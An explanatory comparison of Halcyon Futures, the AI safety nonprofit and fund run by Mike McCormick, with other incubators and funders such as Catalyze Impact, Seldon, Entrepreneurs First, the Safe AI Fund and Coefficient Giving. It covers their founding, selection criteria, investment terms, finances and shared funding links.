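# Halcyon Futures compared with other AI safety incubators and funders

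## What Halcyon Futures is and how it works

Halcyon Futures is a small American nonprofit that helps experienced founders, executives and officials move into work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. It advises them on leaving their jobs, introduces them to researchers and each other, sometimes pays them while they look for a project, and helps them start organisations. A linked venture capital fund, Halcyon Ventures, buys stakes in companies working on the same dangers and seeks a return for its investors. Mike McCormick, a former venture capitalist, founded and runs both.

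AI safety covers efforts to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because they escape human control. Halcyon's scope is somewhat wider. It mentors fellows at MATS, a research training programme in AI safety. MATS's description of that work, *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)*, lists three areas in which Halcyon backs projects: AI safety and alignment (getting systems to do what people intend), biosecurity, and critical cybersecurity. These areas cover better protective equipment and the screening of DNA orders, as well as methods for inspecting the inside of a model. The reasoning is that no single safeguard can be relied on alone. If an AI model might help someone make a pandemic virus, stockpiled masks and quickly developed vaccines also reduce the danger from AI.

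McCormick gives the fullest account of how Halcyon operates in *Mike McCormick*, an October 2025 interview with the investor Tommy Shaughnessy on The Delphi Podcast. He is a founder speaking to a sympathetic host. Company announcements and tax data support parts of his account but complicate others.

### Four kinds of backer

New organisations in this field can get help from four kinds of backer. A grantmaker gives money for work it wants done, at any stage, and takes no ownership in return. An incubator helps earliest, often before the founder has a settled idea or a co-founder. It offers introductions, advice and sometimes a first sum of money, and may take a stake. An accelerator takes young companies through a fixed-length programme, usually in exchange for shares. A venture fund invests other people's money in companies, from the first fundraising round onwards, and has to try to return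 it with a profit. People in the field use these terms loosely. The directory *Founder Toolkit*, for instance, lists both Halcyon Futures and Seldon Lab under "incubator", though Seldon Lab's 12-week programme for very young companies is an accelerator by the definition above.

Halcyon fills three of the four roles. The nonprofit makes grants and incubates, and the fund invests. Neither runs an accelerator, and McCormick told Shaughnessy that the path from a first conversation to an investment is different for every founder. He considers the career advice and the retreats most important, but they do not fit neatly into any of the four roles.

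### From venture capital to a nonprofit

McCormick went to San Francisco around 2011, worked on a couple of startups, then founded a small venture firm and ran it for two or three years. He then joined GreatPoint Ventures (GPV), a much larger firm, and became a partner. In 2022 he had to decide whether to commit to GPV for the long term. He had been thinking about very powerful AI since 2016 or 2017, and the Covid pandemic had persuaded him that the near future could be radically different. He left and began making grants in AI safety, AI security and biosecurity.

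In Founder Lodge's profile *Halcyon Futures*, McCormick says he founded Halcyon in 2023, and the nonprofit's tax data also start that year. An online career profile, *Mike Mccormick*, lists him as running Halcyon Futures from 2022, probably because it counts the year of independent grantmaking. The same profile dates the venture fund to 2025.

McCormick gave The Delphi Podcast two reasons for starting with a nonprofit instead of staying in ordinary venture capital. First, a partner at a large firm must persuade the investment committee, which may reject an unusual idea. (He also said he wanted to run something of his own; at GPV he would have been the most junior partner.) Second, investment can only pay for things that someone will eventually buy. A think tank drafting rules for AI developers, a campaign to explain the risks to the public, and much basic research have no customers, so funding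 them requires giving money away.

That is a good argument for having a nonprofit, but it doesn't explain why a fund should follow. McCormick's reason is that large companies will have to handle some parts of the problem, and they need investors who share their purpose. He also thinks it helped to start the nonprofit first. Big venture firms employ a "platform team" to help their companies find customers, recruits and contacts. McCormick compares Halcyon Futures to a platform team built in advance, since it had spent two years getting to know AI laboratories, researchers, lawmakers and the security chiefs of large companies before the fund arrived.

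Running both a nonprofit and a fund creates a tension. Donors pay for the nonprofit and expect nothing back, while the fund's investors hope for a profit and benefit from the network that the donations built. Some staff work on both sides. MATS, for example, lists McCormick's colleague Ross Matican as "Investor & Grantmaker". McCormick says he does not care whether the people he advises start companies or nonprofits, so long as the project is ambitious and makes the world more secure. That may well be true, but an adviser who also runs a fund gains something when someone they advise chooses to start a company, and in the interview McCormick set out no rule for handling such cases. He would presumably reply that the fund's investors are, as he put it, nearly all there for the mission.

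### The people Halcyon looks for

McCormick's case for Halcyon is that the AI safety field can put off experienced leaders. Much of the field grew out of the rationalist community around Berkeley, which took up AI risk early, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. People in the field tend to be young. McCormick describes a 40-year-old who has built and run a big company, becomes worried about AI, and goes to a safety conference where everybody else seems to be 23 and slightly odd. The visitor meets nobody who feels like a peer and drifts away. McCormick says he means no insult and has friends in that world. Halcyon is meant to keep people like this 40-year-old involved in AI safety.

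He bases this on a theory of motivation from the French thinker René Girard, that people copy those they respect and few want to go first. So Halcyon tries to arrange for a successful founder to have dinner with another founder who has sold a company to Google, or with a billionaire who now gives money to the cause. He argues that senior people are worth the effort because a good leader can raise money and recruit staff, so one such person may be worth more to the field than the equivalent sum in grants.

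The gap is hard to measure, which weakens the argument. McCormick describes a recognisable type of person and his own experience of changing careers without knowing where to find like-minded people, but he gives no count of the executives who entered the field and left again. Halcyon also works with less eminent people. For its projects at MATS, it seeks fellows with strong technical skills and rough ideas who are ready to build something, and generalists with at least five years of experience in recruiting or operations. The generalists' tasks include going through thousands of people in Halcyon's contact database and matching them with its companies and other priorities. This work is closer to a recruitment agency's than to a peer network's, though the two can support each other.

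### How Goodfire came about

McCormick's main example of the method is Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. When McCormick met Eric Ho, he was running RippleMatch, a recruiting company backed by Goldman Sachs, among others. Ho had begun to worry about where AI was going but did not know whether he wanted to start a company, start a nonprofit or take time away to think.

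McCormick first asked Ho whether he would quit if Halcyon gave him and RippleMatch's head of AI career-transition grants, money to live on while they worked out what to do next. Ho said yes, spoke to his board and left. McCormick does not name the colleague, but in *Goodfire*, South Park Commons, an investor in the company, identifies Dan Balsam as RippleMatch's former head of AI and a co-founder of Goodfire.

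The two men then explored their options. Halcyon held a retreat where it introduced them to leading AI researchers and potential founders. Ho also posted ideas for profit-making alignment organisations on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety community talks. He and commenters discussed possibilities such as proving online that someone is human and filtering out harmful information. Neither has much to do with what Goodfire became, so the choice of what to build seems to have been open at that point.

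They settled on mechanistic interpretability. People can see a language model's inputs and outputs, but the computation in between is a mass of numbers that nobody designed by hand. Interpretability researchers try to work out which patterns in those numbers correspond to which concepts, and then to change the model's behaviour by altering those patterns directly. In Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Ho explained the appeal by comparing it to medicine, where researchers can watch how patients respond to a drug but would be foolish not to study what it does in the cell too. He expects AI to run critical parts of society, and wants people to be able to understand and correct it before it does. McCormick also saw a commercial case, since a hospital using a model to diagnose cancer would want to know why the model reached its answer.

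The last step was investment. "We invested in the seed," McCormick told The Delphi Podcast, referring to a company's first substantial round of funding. When Goodfire announced its $7 million seed round in August 2024, *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) named seven investing firms and mentioned "several notable angels", individuals investing their own money. Halcyon is not among the seven firms, and its fund did not yet exist if the 2025 date is right. McCormick's career profile includes Goodfire in a list that mixes the fund's investments with "previous" ones. Most likely, McCormick invested personally or through some earlier vehicle and used "we" loosely. The record is consistent with his having invested, but Goodfire is poor evidence of how Halcyon Ventures itself invests.

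McCormick leaves out Goodfire's third founder, Tom McGrath, who had started the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Ho and Balsam came from a recruiting company and probably could not have raised $7 million for interpretability research without someone like him. If Halcyon introduced them to McGrath, it played a large part in the founding. If they met him some other way, Halcyon still helped by getting two able people out of their jobs and into the right conversations. Goodfire has since been valued at $1.25 billion, according to its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*.

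This path seems to be the exception, judging by McCormick's figures. He says most of the people Halcyon works with have received no grant, because many are already well off or can change jobs quickly without help; they come to be around people like themselves. He estimates that only about a third of the fund's investments, "maybe a quarter", came out of the nonprofit's work on careers. One of these is the AI Underwriting Company, which insures businesses against failures of AI products and whose founder had first received a career-transition grant. The rest were companies raising a first or second round, which the fund met much as any other venture fund would.

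### How the fund chooses

McCormick is the only general partner of Halcyon Ventures, which means he manages the fund and decides what it buys. He recalls that at GPV, winning over a company's chief executive was about 20% of the work of getting a deal done, and winning over the investment committee was the other 80%. Halcyon Ventures has no investment committee, but he concedes that this makes a great deal depend on one person's judgement. He leans on an advisory board that, by his description, includes people who lead alignment research at Anthropic and cybersecurity at DeepMind, founders of the UK's AI Safety Institute and a former president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator. The nonprofit, Halcyon Futures, has outside advisers as well, including Ryan Kidd of MATS, who also advises Catalyze Impact, an incubator for AI safety research organisations.

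McCormick looks to fund projects that would be worth having under almost any view of AI policy, such as tools that make AI infrastructure harder to break into. At one retreat, Halcyon drew a grid on the floor, with slower or faster development on one axis and more or less central control on the other, and asked about 20 leaders to stand where they thought the world should be. McCormick says his own position on the grid changes.

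He looks for two things in founders. The first is a particular reason why this person, out of the 25 who have had the same idea, should carry it out. His example is a company, still secret at the time of the interview, that plans very large data centres secure enough to keep out foreign intelligence services. A 25-year-old former Google product manager would have a hard time convincing him, while someone who had spent 20 years in American intelligence defending critical infrastructure would find it much easier.

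He also wants founders who care about the problem for its own sake, but he admits this is hard to judge because good founders are good at working out what an investor wants to hear. He even hesitates to describe his criteria in public for that reason. So he looks for sacrifices, such as leaving a prestigious and well-paid career, since these are hard to fake and easy to check. He also likes founders who are interested in how their company will be governed once it grows. For example, they might consider appointing independent directors with a record of caring about such things, or becoming a public benefit corporation like Goodfire, a legal form that commits a company to a social purpose alongside profit. Much of the rest is instinct. He turned against one founder who said every week, for about six weeks, that the round would close the following week, and he concedes that judging by "the vibe"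 sounds unscientific and may be unfair.

The nonprofit helps most at this point, because McCormick has typically known the founders who come through its career work for more than a year before he invests. Other founders sometimes give an investor 48 hours to decide.

### The nonprofit's finances

Halcyon Futures files Form 990-PF, the annual US tax return for private foundations. Grantable's *Halcyon Futures Inc*, a summary of those returns, covers 2023 and 2024.

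| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3,567,280 | $2,116,383 |
| Expenses | $141,458 | $1,706,677 |
| Total assets | $3,440,099 | $3,348,422 |
| Grants | none listed | $185,000 (three grants) |

In its first year, then, Halcyon Futures raised money and spent hardly any of it. In 2024 it spent twelve times as much, and the three grants came to about 11% of the total. For a body that describes itself partly as a grantmaker this is a low share, but it fits McCormick's statement that people come to Halcyon for the network more than the money. (The 2024 figures have a loose end. Revenue exceeded expenses by about $410,000 while assets fell by about $92,000, so something else, perhaps a debt paid off, must explain the difference.)

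The career-transition grants are harder to trace. Grantable lists three recipients, all organisations, and neither Ho nor Balsam appears. Halcyon Futures may have recorded payments to individuals under another heading, or the money may have come from elsewhere, since McCormick was making grants before the nonprofit existed. If Halcyon Futures did pay the two men in 2023, their grants and everything else it did that year cost no more than $141,458 in total.

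## How Halcyon differs from other incubators and funders

Most AI safety funders choose among projects, but Halcyon more often chooses a person, usually someone senior, and helps them find a project. A founder considering Halcyon would probably also look at five other organisations. Catalyze Impact, a nonprofit incubator, helps people find a co-founder and start an AI safety organisation. Seldon runs an accelerator in San Francisco for young AI security companies. Entrepreneurs First (EF), which invests in people before they have a company, created the def/acc programme for founders of defensive technology. The Safe AI Fund, run by former Y Combinator president Geoff Ralston, buys small stakes in startups. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, makes by far the largest grants in the field.

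The table sets out the main facts. A SAFE is a contract under which an investor pays now and receives shares later.

| | Who gets in | Idea or company needed? | Form of help | Results | Money | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halcyon | Mostly experienced founders, executives and officials | No | Individual advice, introductions, retreats | Nonprofits and companies | No standard terms; $185,000 in grants in 2024, plus the fund's investments | AI safety, biosecurity, critical cybersecurity |
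| Catalyze Impact | Researchers and generalists who know some AI safety | No | Individual help; a cohort in 2024/25 | Nonprofits and companies | Stipend, then introductions to donors and investors | AI safety, security and resilience |
| Seldon | Technical founders, preferably in teams | An early company or a firm plan for one | Three-month cohort | Companies | Up to $500,000 invested | AI security and assurance |
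| EF's def/acc (2024 terms) | Individuals and a few existing teams | No | Cohort, 12 weeks plus 12 | Companies | Stipend, then $125,000 for 8% and $125,000 on a SAFE | Defensive technology of every kind |
| Safe AI Fund | Startups, mainly American | An early company | Weekly office hours | Companies | $100,000 on a SAFE with a $10 million cap | AI safety, very broadly defined |
| Coefficient Giving | Organisations and individuals | Usually a proposal | Grants | Mostly nonprofits | About $400 million in 2025 | Catastrophic risks, in its AI work |

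### Starting without an idea

Like Halcyon, Entrepreneurs First accepts people who do not yet have an idea for an organisation. It assesses every applicant as an individual, before they have a business or a co-founder, and reports that 80% of participants find a co-founder within eight weeks. But it recommends its programmes mainly to people early in their careers. Older applicants have a separate London programme, which requires at least seven years' experience and a part in founding an earlier startup. A bank's head of security who has 20 years in the job but has never helped found a startup would not qualify, though she is close to the kind of person Halcyon wants.

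Catalyze Impact looks for a different kind of person than Halcyon does. When it advertised its pilot programme in 2024, it asked applicants either to bring a rough plan for an AI safety research organisation or to be willing to work on someone else's. It wanted technical people who understood the field, generalists who could handle finance, hiring and law, and people with some of both. An introductory course in AI safety was enough background for the generalists.

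In November and December, participants in the pilot worked online in trial partnerships, developing their plans together and finding out whether they got on. Those who wanted to continue, and whom Catalyze judged a good fit, then spent January in London building their organisations, with mentors, a stipend on request and introductions to funders. People may also find co-founders at Halcyon's retreats and dinners, but Halcyon has no comparable way to test a partnership before the two people commit to it.

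Eleven organisations took part, and Catalyze Impact later introduced them to potential funders. Three were companies and at least five were nonprofits or expected to become nonprofits. Their work ranged from tamper-proof boxes for AI chips to legal protection for whistleblowers at AI laboratories. Although the programme was built around finding co-founders, at least seven of the eleven named only one founder. One of these was still looking for money to pay three technical co-founders. Some participants may have arrived with their own project and never met the right partner. The pilot may therefore have helped participants more through concentrated support than by matching them with co-founders.

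### Cohorts and individual help

A cohort gives founders a deadline and a group of peers, but they must all start on the same day. Seldon Lab runs the strictest of the current programmes. For its second batch, from January to April 2026, it sought five to ten teams to work in person in San Francisco. It offered them initial funding, advice on which problem to tackle and how to sell the product, and help finding first customers and later investors. The batch had six teams, and Seldon scheduled their demo day, when founders pitch to an audience, for 16 April. An executive who must first work things out with a board and a family would struggle to fit into such a schedule, whereas Halcyon can wait until that person is ready.

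Halcyon can also start helping founders earlier than an accelerator such as Seldon. When a commenter on Seldon's funding appeal asked what difference the first batch had made to its companies, Esben Kran, one of Seldon's two founders, replied that Seldon had kept out a predatory investor, helped companies re-register as public benefit corporations and brought in at least $565,000 of investment that they would not otherwise have received. He said Seldon had less effect on their strategy, because founders of this type have strong opinions. Kran was judging his own programme, so the investment figure needs some caution. His admission about strategy is easier to believe. A team has usually settled what it wants to build by the time it enters an accelerator, whereas Halcyon began advising Eric Ho before he had left his recruiting company.

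Catalyze Impact has moved from the first approach towards the second. While hiring in autumn 2025, it announced that it would run several programmes a year from 2026, and it planned an American office. Catalyze reported that more than 200 people had applied to the pilot, and that participants believed the programme had either made their organisation possible or sped it up by 11 months on average. That is a large effect for a programme of about three months, but the estimate relies on participants' own guesses about what they would have done without the help, and Catalyze had no comparison group of similar founders.

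By March 2026, Catalyze's plan had shifted to "highly customized" support for individual founders. Longterm Wiki's *The Program* preserves Catalyze's own description from that month. The total had risen only to about 15 organisations, most of which had raised at least six figures. Founders could also put questions to outside experts, including Ho, now Goodfire's chief executive. These changes make Catalyze much more like Halcyon. The main remaining difference is seniority, though Halcyon also has its own venture fund, while Catalyze refers founders to outside funders.

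### What the money costs a founder

The Safe AI Fund has the simplest terms. It invests $100,000 through a SAFE (simple agreement for future equity) with a $10 million cap, according to the listing *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund*, and Ralston holds weekly office hours with the founders. Under a SAFE, the investor gets no shares until the company next sells shares at a set price. The cap is the highest company value at which the investment can convert into shares, which protects early investors if the share price rises.

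Suppose the cap is post-money, meaning that the $10 million includes the money raised on SAFEs. The fund's share just before the new investors come in is then:

$100,000 ÷ $10,000,000 = 1%

If the new investors buy 20% of the company, everyone who was there before keeps four-fifths of what they had:

1% × 0.8 = 0.8%

(This ignores any extra shares the company sets aside for staff.) If the round values the company at $40 million including the new money, the fund's 0.8% is worth $320,000. Without a cap, its $100,000 would have bought only 0.25%. A company worth less than the cap would have to give the fund more than 1%, because the money would convert at the lower value.

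A pre-money cap excludes the SAFE money from the $10 million. The fund would start with 0.99% ($100,000 ÷ $10,100,000), or less if the company had also sold other SAFEs. The published terms don't specify which kind of cap applies, but the standard Y Combinator contract has used a post-money cap since 2018, and Y Combinator's former president probably uses one too.

EF takes much more equity per dollar in its first investment than the Safe AI Fund does. Its co-founder Matt Clifford set out the terms in *Introducing def/acc at EF* (2024). EF paid living expenses for 12 weeks while people looked for a co-founder and an idea. It could then invest $125,000 for 8% of the company, or $15,625 per percentage point. The Safe AI Fund pays $100,000 for one point at its cap. EF also invested a second $125,000 through a "most favoured nation" SAFE, which has no cap of its own but lets EF claim the best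 terms the company gives later SAFE investors. If a later investor got a post-money cap of $10 million, EF's second investment would bring it another 1.25%, giving it 9.25% in total for $250,000.

That looks steep, but EF takes a bigger risk by supporting people who have no company, some of whom never start one that EF wants to own part of. The successful founders in effect pay for the others. Successful founders also get another 12 weeks of help with raising their next round, and Microsoft offered the startups in the def/acc cohort up to $350,000 in cloud credits.

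Seldon invests up to $500,000 in each startup, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Request For Startups, AI Security*. Seldon is a public benefit corporation and has sold its own SAFEs through Manifund, a platform for charitable funding, where any returns go back into the funder's Manifund balance. It also received $53,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaking programme, without giving shares in return. Halcyon also uses both charitable and investment money, but keeps the two in separate bodies.

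A $100,000 grant, by contrast, would leave the founders owning the whole company, though they must spend the money on the agreed work and may have to meet targets before receiving the rest. A nonprofit usually has little choice but to seek grants. It has no shares to sell, so the Safe AI Fund, Seldon and EF cannot invest in it on their usual terms.

Catalyze Impact avoids this problem by running two networks, one for each legal form. It invited people who could give at least $15,000 a year to join a circle that funds nonprofits, and people who could invest at least $20,000 a year to join an investor network. In each nonprofit round, donors see three to six proposals and either choose among them or leave the choice to an expert. Catalyze suggested that $50,000 to $300,000 could launch an organisation, but at least six of the eleven in its pilot wanted $400,000 or more, so even a successful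 round would have left many of them looking for other donors. Teams can approach Halcyon before choosing a legal form.

### How broadly each defines safety

The Safe AI Fund and def/acc both have a very broad scope. Clifford's def/acc programme covered pandemics, cybercrime, powerful AI and nuclear war. He argued that a society can respond to dangerous technology by restricting it or by building better defences, and that better defences involve almost no trade-off because people who disagree about regulation can all support them. Missile defence was one of his examples.

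The obvious objection from people worried about extreme risks is that def/acc's theme is too broad. A tool that diagnoses illness or a weapon that shoots down drones may be useful, profitable and count as defensive, yet do almost nothing to stop an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes control. Clifford could reply that he never limited the programme to extreme risks, and that a broad theme attracts able founders who would ignore a narrow one. That is a fair defence of def/acc as an investment programme. But for a donor who cares chiefly about extreme risks, the programme's value depends on how many of its companies work on them, and the theme alone doesn't ensure that many will.

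The current list of programmes at Entrepreneurs First (EF) runs into 2027 and includes no def/acc stream. A founder can still bring a defensive idea to a general programme, but others there may be working in any field. EF's *2026-Q1 Portfolio News* (2026) covers companies making crop-design software, warehouse robots and an egg substitute, as well as an AI cybersecurity company that Halcyon Ventures has also backed.

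Ralston is equally relaxed about subject matter. In TechCrunch's *Former Y Combinator president Geoff Ralston launches new AI 'safety' fund*, he said he defined safe AI "very broadly", though he would not back fully autonomous weapons. In *Accelerating Safely*, he said he hoped to fund companies making tools for interpreting models and warning of new pathogens, but also tools for negotiating trade deals, which are only loosely related to AI safety.

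Ralston's fund backs only for-profit companies, but he conceded in *How profits can drive AI safety* that purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to address some of the gravest dangers, including misaligned systems that threaten human survival. Those dangers require public money, international cooperation and long-term research. McCormick started Halcyon as a nonprofit for much the same reason, so it can pay for work that Ralston's fund cannot.

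Halcyon's scope is somewhere in the middle. The projects it offers fellows at MATS include securing the numerical weights that make up a trained model, protecting data centres, and using public information to monitor large clusters of AI chips. All of these bear on who can use or steal the most powerful systems. The list also includes AI-based cyber defence and hardening critical infrastructure, which have plenty of ordinary customers, so a company in those areas could end up building whatever sells. Seldon faces the same risk and listed it in its funding appeal among the most likely ways its second batch could fail.

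Coefficient Giving has the strictest test, at least in its AI work. In its call for proposals on AI governance, it ruled out projects that were not likely to have a major bearing on global catastrophic risks from AI. Several of the companies Ralston wants would fail that test.

### The scale of Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving made 226 public AI safety grants in 2025, worth about $400 million, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest compiled in summer 2026. Those grants averaged nearly $1.8 million, compared with about $62,000 for Halcyon Futures' three grants in 2024. The bulletin projects that Coefficient will give about $1 billion in 2026 and puts its AI safety staff at 70.

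Its grant to Resolution, a nonprofit that aims to make alignment research more rigorous, is even larger. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the $160 million into a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much computing power the work needs. The full amount is about 94 times what Halcyon Futures spent in 2024. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands 160M commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet".

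Coefficient, a large grantmaker, can evidently help start a new organisation without an incubator, and before the organisation has proved itself, if it trusts the people involved. Resolution was founded in June 2026 and announced its grant from Coefficient in July. Coefficient confirmed the grant only six weeks after the two first spoke.

Coefficient has also begun to look for founders. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, the head of its AI governance and policy team advertised for recruiters to headhunt them and offered $5,000 for a successful referral. Coefficient then closed its governance call on 25 January 2026, explaining in a notice reproduced by Granted AI that staff would spend more time finding and filling gaps themselves. This is close to Halcyon's own work, but Coefficient starts from a gap and looks for someone to fill it, while Halcyon tends to start from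 the person.

### Four founders

Halcyon is the best fit for an executive who wants to leave a large company and work on AI risk but has no idea what to do, since it offers advice and introductions before there is anything to fund. Coefficient's recruiters might also approach the executive about a gap they have already identified. Another Granted AI listing describes Coefficient's programme for career changes, which is open to people at any stage and pays for activities such as graduate study, professional training and self-study, though an executive with savings may need peers more than money. EF's programme for experienced founders is another option, but only for someone who has helped to start a company before and wants to start another.

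A researcher with a plan and no co-founder should probably begin with Catalyze. It knows the field, accepts nonprofits and will look for a partner with the skills the researcher lacks. EF also helps people find co-founders and has a far larger pool of them, but the researcher would have to build a company that investors want, with someone who may have no interest in AI safety. Seldon accepts individuals but prefers teams. Halcyon might help if the researcher already has a link to it, for instance through MATS, though finding co-founders for researchers is not its main business.

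Two founders with a prototype and a registered company have the widest choice of funders, because Seldon, the Safe AI Fund and Halcyon Ventures all invest at this stage. Seldon suits founders who can spend three months in San Francisco and need customers quickly. The Safe AI Fund offers less money but lets founders stay where they are, and McKay reports in *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups* that Ralston also coaches them on applying to Y Combinator. The founders could take money from more than one of these investors, but they should first ask what share of the company Seldon wants, since $500,000 is a good deal for 5% and a poor one for 25%. Halcyon's advantage would be its contacts among AI laboratories and security chiefs, which matter more if the startup will sell to those groups.

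Coefficient Giving is the only realistic choice among the six for an established research nonprofit that needs $10 million. That is more than five times Coefficient's average AI safety grant in 2025, but it has made larger grants. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the nonprofit Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Halcyon could introduce the nonprofit seeking $10 million to wealthy donors or help it hire an experienced manager, but the sum is almost six times what Halcyon Futures spent in 2024. Outside the six, Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, directed about $60 million to AI safety in 2025 and might provide part of the money.

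## Where Halcyon's money meets that of other funders

Halcyon has fewer funding links with the other five organisations than their common interests might suggest. The clearest is with the Safe AI Fund, since both back the Alignment Project, a British research programme. Coefficient Giving has no known funding link with Halcyon.

Funders can be connected in five ways that are easy to confuse. They can pay into the same programme, invest in a company in the same round, or support the same organisation at different times. One can also give money to another, or they can share advisers and mentors without exchanging money. A joint programme requires some agreement between its backers, but two investors in the same company may never have spoken.

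| Organisation | Closest connection with Halcyon | Is there shared funding? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe AI Fund | Both back the Alignment Project | Yes, but neither one's share is public |
| Entrepreneurs First (EF) | Co-founder Matt Clifford invested in Asymmetric Security alongside Halcyon Ventures | Clifford invested personally; EF probably shares a company with Halcyon by another route |
| Seldon | One database lists it as an investor in Asymmetric Security | Uncertain |
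| Catalyze Impact | Ryan Kidd advises both | None known |
| Coefficient Giving | None known | None known |

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, runs the Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to work on alignment. The project opened in July 2025 with more than £15 million. Its backers included Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund, the AI company Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the charity Schmidt Sciences, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million and for computing time from Amazon. Private investors were to provide venture capital for companies working on alignment.

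By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. More than 800 applications came in from 42 countries. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that 101 of them reached the final stage and 60 won grants. If the whole £27 million went to those projects, the average grant was £450,000.

Halcyon's share is unpublished. If it came from the nonprofit, it was probably a small part of the total. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put the opening sum at $20 million. Everything Halcyon Futures owned at the end of 2024 was worth only a sixth of that, though it may have raised more during 2025.

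Halcyon may not have contributed any grants. According to the UK AI Security Institute's guide for applicants, *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), nonprofits and universities could receive grants, while companies could receive investment in exchange for shares. Some of the funders accepted applications from companies, and some could score applications by their own methods. So the backers did not simply pool their money and let the Institute spend it. For example, Brooks reported in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (2026) that the Canadian research organisation CIFAR committed $1 million and funded four Canadian projects through its own research programme.

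The Safe AI Fund invests only in companies, so it presumably joined to provide venture capital. A forum post from that summer, *Call for alignment, control, & interp startup proposals*, is consistent with this. It invited startups to seek $100,000 to $2 million and named the fund's head, Ralston, as a collaborator on the project.

Halcyon could have contributed in either way. The official lists of backers name Halcyon Futures, the nonprofit, which is weak evidence for grants. But people often use that name for both bodies, as MATS does when it lists Matican as an investor at Halcyon Futures.

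The investment side of the project is also harder to follow. Schmidt Sciences (2025) announced at the launch that the project would "seek venture capital", which suggests investors had not yet promised a fixed sum. The 60 awards announced in February were all grants, so they don't show whether Halcyon or Ralston has invested in any company through the project.

Halcyon's place in the coalition does not show that it helped choose the research. The Institute's team worked with shortlisted applicants on their proposals, which expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed. Halcyon staff may have been among the reviewers, but there is no public evidence that they were.

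In February the UK AI Security Institute expected to open a second round in the summer. It has since closed applications, and the Institute's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. Halcyon is still listed as a supporter, but that doesn't necessarily mean it has given more money.

### Asymmetric Security's first round

In January 2026, Halcyon Ventures invested alongside people from two of the other organisations in Asymmetric Security's $4.2 million funding round. The company uses AI to investigate break-ins to computer systems. Its software gathers evidence from email, login systems and cloud applications, works out what the attacker did, and passes uncertain cases to human investigators.

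Susa Ventures led Asymmetric Security's funding round, and Halcyon Ventures, Overlook Ventures and several individuals joined it, according to Arghire's *Asymmetric Security Emerges From Stealth With $4.2 Million in Funding*. A lead investor normally negotiates the terms, which the others then accept or decline, and often puts in the most money. The amount each investor put in is not public.

Startup Mag (2026) names three of the individual investors, former Microsoft strategist Charlie Songhurst, EF's Matt Clifford, and Ralston. All three invested as angels, so Clifford's investment isn't evidence that EF bought shares in this round, and Ralston's isn't evidence that the Safe AI Fund did. EF and Halcyon probably do have a company in common, the AI cybersecurity business in EF's newsletter, but that link doesn't depend on Clifford's investment.

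Seldon's part is less clear. VCBacked's *Asymmetric Security*, an entry in a startup database, lists Seldon Lab first among the company's top investors, but neither news account of the round mentions Seldon. Seldon might have invested earlier, since the company dates from 2025, but the database puts the company's total funding at $4.2 million, exactly the size of this round, so that total can't include a separate earlier investment. Either Seldon's money was part of the $4.2 million, or the total omits it, or the entry is wrong. An announcement from Seldon or the company would be much better evidence.

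The round also doesn't show that Halcyon, EF and the Safe AI Fund planned their investments together. Asymmetric's chief executive, Alexis Carlier, had co-founded the Centre for the Governance of AI and led AI security programmes at the research organisation RAND and at Oxford, so investors who worry about AI could easily have known Carlier independently. Investors also offered more money than Asymmetric wanted to take, so the company could probably have filled the round without any one of the smaller investors.

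### Investors who came later

When Halcyon and large venture firms support the same founder, Halcyon usually helps early and the larger firms invest later. McCormick helped Goodfire's founders leave their jobs, and the company later raised a much larger second round. He told The Delphi Podcast that the investors in that round included Anthropic and the venture firms Menlo and Lightspeed.

The AI Underwriting Company followed a similar path. Halcyon gave its founder, Rune Kvist, a career-transition grant while he was experimenting with insurance as a way to make AI safer, and later invested in the company. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, and the venture firm Emergence also invested. The grant clearly came before the investments, but McCormick did not say whether Halcyon invested in the same round as the others.

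McCormick takes these cases as proof that mainstream investors care about problems Halcyon considers important. He says many venture capitalists shrug when asked about "AI safety", a phrase he rarely uses himself, but become interested when asked about tools that make models easier to steer, or insurance that lets a large company use AI with confidence. Goodfire and the AI Underwriting Company support his claim.

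They also make Halcyon's investments look less necessary. If Menlo and Lightspeed are eager to pay for interpretability, a good interpretability company can probably raise money without a specialist safety fund. McCormick's best answer is that Halcyon wants to be a founder's first investor and the one most committed to the mission, which could matter later if other shareholders push for growth at the expense of safety. That is plausible, but the effect depends on how much say Halcyon has, and a small early shareholder often has little.

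None of this shows that the later investors backed these companies because Halcyon had. They could judge Goodfire by its research and team, and the AI Underwriting Company by whether customers wanted its policies. Halcyon may have made introductions, as it does for many founders, but in the interview McCormick did not claim to have brought in any of the investors he named.

### The three grants of 2024

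In 2024 Halcyon Futures gave $100,000 to Center for New Data in Atlanta, $65,000 to Clarity AI Research in Sacramento and $20,000 to Manifold for Charity in San Francisco. Grantable lists all three grants as general support, which normally lets the recipient decide how to use the money. This makes it hard to tell what Halcyon hoped to achieve, especially with the largest grant, because neither Center for New Data's name nor the stated purpose connects it to AI safety.

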